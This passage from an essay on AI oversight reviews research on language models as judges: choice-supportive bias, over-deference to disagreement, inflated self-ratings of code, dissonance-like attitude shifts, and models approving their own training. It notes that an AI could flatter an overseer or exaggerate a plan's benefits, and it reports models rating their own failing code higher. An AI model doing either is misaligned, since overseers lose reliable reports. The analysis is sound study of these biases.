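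The method also leaves the AI with a reason to influence the overseer when she gives her approval. It stops the AI from gaining through plans that take several steps, but the AI can flatter her or exaggerate a plan's benefits in a single step. Even if the AI could no longer gain from people eventually accepting B, it could still gain by making B sound better than A.

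## Language models as the later judge

The overseer who approves an AI's steps can be a language model. Developers already use language models to rate other models' answers, and language models played the customers in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop during training. Coding assistants often review their own work before anyone else sees it.

If a language model applies a later-approval criterion, its verdict may reflect an acceptance shift of its own. A line in the conversation about what it chose can be enough to cause this shift, without years of living with the outcome. Experiments have measured the shift in models' answers and ratings, but they do not show that a model feels discomfort or wants to have been right.

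### Showing a model its first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. Each model answered, received advice that supposedly came from a second model with a stated accuracy, and then answered again. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. When answering again, the model could see its first answer in half of the conditions and saw "xx" in its place in the other half.

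In this experiment, the researchers could hide the model's first answer from it because its only record of that answer was the text of the conversation. They noted the answer and the model's confidence in it, then deleted the answer. This would not work with people, who would remember what they had said. The researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave to each option, adjusted to match how often it was right.

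The main results come from Google's Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in every condition.

| Measure | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer after disagreement | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Overconfidence after blank advice | 0.1 points | 21.0 points |

The last row is the clearest. When the advice was blank, seeing the first answer gave the model no new information about the city. Yet its confidence in that answer was 21 percentage points too high, and it never switched answers. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

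In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying the earlier answer.

Seeing its first answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it when the researchers said the answer came from another model of similar size. It then switched 33.2% of the time with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden. The model should have given more weight to another model's answer, which would have been new information, than to its own, which came from the same knowledge it was about to use again. Henkel and Mather's students likewise favoured whichever option they believed they had chosen. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also stuck to their first answers more when they could see them.

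### Giving way to disagreement

Gemma and GPT-4o also overreacted to advice that contradicted them. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By the rules of probability, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The model in the example should therefore keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after disagreement. A drop that large would lower the example model's confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. After agreement, Gemma's confidence moved only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made models too deferential.

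Some newer models also accept false claims about what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick the better of two chatbot answers and explain why. In the next message, Wu calmly told them that they had picked the other one, much as in the card trick with photographs of faces. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

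Some of the resistance depended on the models having written down reasons. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every error. In another condition, the message named the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind, and the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

A model's later approval can therefore depend heavily on how someone asks for it. A company that shows a model its earlier favourable verdict will tend to get the same verdict again, and a critic who objects will often get the model to withdraw it. Human raters would not easily replace models, because when Wu ran the swap on 50 people doing the same kind of rating, they missed 91% of the swaps.

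### Finding merit in the chosen candidate

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted Henkel and Mather's memory test for 17 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model chose between pairs of options and then said which option each feature belonged to. Most were more accurate about the good features of options they had chosen than of options they had rejected. The models misread the original descriptions rather than forgetting them, since the descriptions were still in the conversation. Larger models tended to be less biased, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

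GPT models also tended to assign bad features to the option they had chosen. This looks more like a general tendency to attach features to whichever option was singled out in the conversation than like a defense of the choice.

A second test did not depend on memory. One model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, assigned at random. Another model was given the decision and explained what the neutral traits meant. GPT-4o then scored how favourable each explanation was, from −5 to 5. Most of the 19 models tested described the chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably or neutrally, and all described the rejected candidate's unfavourably.

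When the prompt said only that a candidate "was chosen", the model presented ordinary traits as merits. This is a worse problem for a later-approval criterion than a model defending its own decisions. When the researchers changed the wording to "was chosen by you", the average score for the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the rejected candidate's fell from −1.6 to −2.3. The evidence that "by you" made a difference is weaker, however, because the reported significance tests compare chosen with rejected candidates within each version of the prompt.

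On the same task, 284 people, most with university degrees, averaged 2.11 for the candidate they chose and −2.17 for the one they rejected. Many of the models had a smaller gap. A biased model may still be better than a biased person, at least for judging job candidates on paper.

### Training the bias away

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, tried to remove the bias with 2,500 training examples. In 2,000 of them, the model saw the same features evaluated both when an option was chosen and when it was rejected, so that the choice no longer predicted the evaluation. The other 500 trained it to rely on the stated facts when comparing options and to match features to the right option.

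In the table, the memory gap is the model's accuracy on the chosen option's good features minus its accuracy on the rejected option's. The evaluation gap is the difference between the scores for the two options' neutral traits.

| Model | Memory gap, before | Memory gap, after | Evaluation gap, before | Evaluation gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.321 | −0.068 | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.120 | 0.010 | 5.30 | 0.20 |
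| Qwen3-235B | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.057 | 0.006 | 5.37 | 0.28 |

The bias fell by an average of 81.5% in the memory test and 94.3% in the evaluation test, according to the researchers' measures, which also count bad features. Asking the models to reason step by step, without extra training, reduced the evaluation bias by 88.2% on average but made Qwen's small memory bias several times larger.

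These are large reductions, but GPT-4o-mini stopped favouring its choice without becoming more accurate overall. Before training, it correctly matched 66% of the chosen option's features and 34% of the rejected option's. Afterwards it matched 47% and 53%, so the average stayed at 50%.

The evaluation test also gives a model credit for scoring both options alike, which is correct only because the traits were neutral. Someone judging real outcomes needs a model that can score the better one higher. The researchers did not test whether the trained models could still do that.

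### Models that mark their own code

Computer code allows a better check because tests can show whether it works. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models fix software bugs and rate from 0 to 10 how likely each fix was to be correct. The study covered ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, across several tasks.

Models rated code straight after writing it, in their next reply, or in a new conversation where it appeared as something a user had supplied. They rated identical code more highly when it appeared as their own earlier work.

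The extra points went mainly to code that failed the tests. A randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 92% when it did so in its next reply and 89% when it did so in the same reply. The bias therefore made working and broken code harder to tell apart, which raising every rating equally would not have done. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

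Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias depended on where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the code. This is another reason for caution about the "by you" result. A developer who tests a model on other people's code may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own.

An easy partial remedy is to ask for the rating in a new conversation that doesn't reveal who did the work or which option won. A person who has lived with a decision for ten years can't do the equivalent. A new conversation doesn't remove every bias, since earlier research found that models also tend to favour their own outputs over others'. All the models in Wu's and Khullar's experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects in the latest systems is unknown.

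### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a version of the essay experiment that Vaidis and colleagues ran on students. The model wrote an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or on an unrelated statistics topic. It then rated Putin's leadership, with instructions to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge of the world.

The model still gave higher ratings after writing a favourable essay than after writing a hostile one. In the larger of two studies, with 900 runs, some prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay. Others said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful, as experimenters often tell people. The gap between the average ratings was 1.76 standard deviations when the model was ordered to write the essay and 2.32 when it nominally had a choice.

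The researchers found it surprising that writing an essay could move the ratings at all. They accept that part of the effect may arise because models tend to continue in the tone of the preceding text, but argue that this cannot explain why the gap widened when the models were nominally given a choice. Better essays do not seem to explain it either, since the difference remained after the researchers controlled for another model's ratings of essay quality. They describe the result as an analogue of human selfhood but leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

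Cummins and colleagues objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it, which suggests that the model is generally sensitive to what is in the prompt. They also pointed out that apparently irrelevant wording can change a model's answers dramatically. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they never claimed that GPT-4o was sentient, only that it mimics dissonance. They also say that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

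The authorship finding is a good explanation of the basic shift but does not by itself explain the effect of choice. Differences in wording might explain that effect, because the prompts that offered a choice differed from the orders in more than the freedom they described. A useful control would vary the wording just as much without mentioning choice.

"Humanlike" is also a doubtful description, because free choice made no difference to the students in 39 laboratories. GPT-4o behaved more like the people in psychology textbooks, which its training text probably included. The effect may not be general among models either. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) ran three classic dissonance experiments, including Brehm's, on people simulated by language models. The version without a built-in theory of attitude change showed no change in any of them.

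A model that has just written a case for a policy is a poor choice to judge that policy in the same conversation, whether or not dissonance is the cause.

### Approving of one's own training

A developer can write down how a language model should behave, train it accordingly and then ask whether it agrees with those values. Anthropic accepts that parts of its constitution for Claude may prove mistaken. Claude's agreement would be reassuring if it were evidence that there are few such parts.

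The difficulty Rawls raised about the psychiatrist's patient also applies to language models. Training aims to produce a model that acts on certain values, and a model that acts on them will probably express approval of them too. If the developer had written different values and trained the model equally well, it would presumably have expressed approval of those instead. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that the values are good, though it is useful evidence that the training worked.

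Howard's reply to Rawls applies here too, since a model might give reasons for its values that convince people who had no part in its training. But then only the reasons matter, and people can assess them without knowing whether the model agrees.

A model's objections to its training may be more informative to a developer than its approval, because they go against what the training encouraged. But the developer would have to ask neutrally. The models in Wu's experiment readily changed their answers under pressure, so an objection that someone has pressed for is hardly better evidence than agreement.

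Unlike a child's upbringing, a language model's training can be repeated with one thing changed. A developer could train two copies of the same model on documents that differ only on a single point, such as whether to volunteer bad news to a user. In new conversations, each copy would then compare the two rules without being told which one it had learned.

If each copy preferred the rule it was trained on, its approval would not be evidence of which rule was better. If both preferred the same rule, one of them would have gone against its training, and its reasons would be worth examining. But both could have learned that preference from the text in their shared earlier training.
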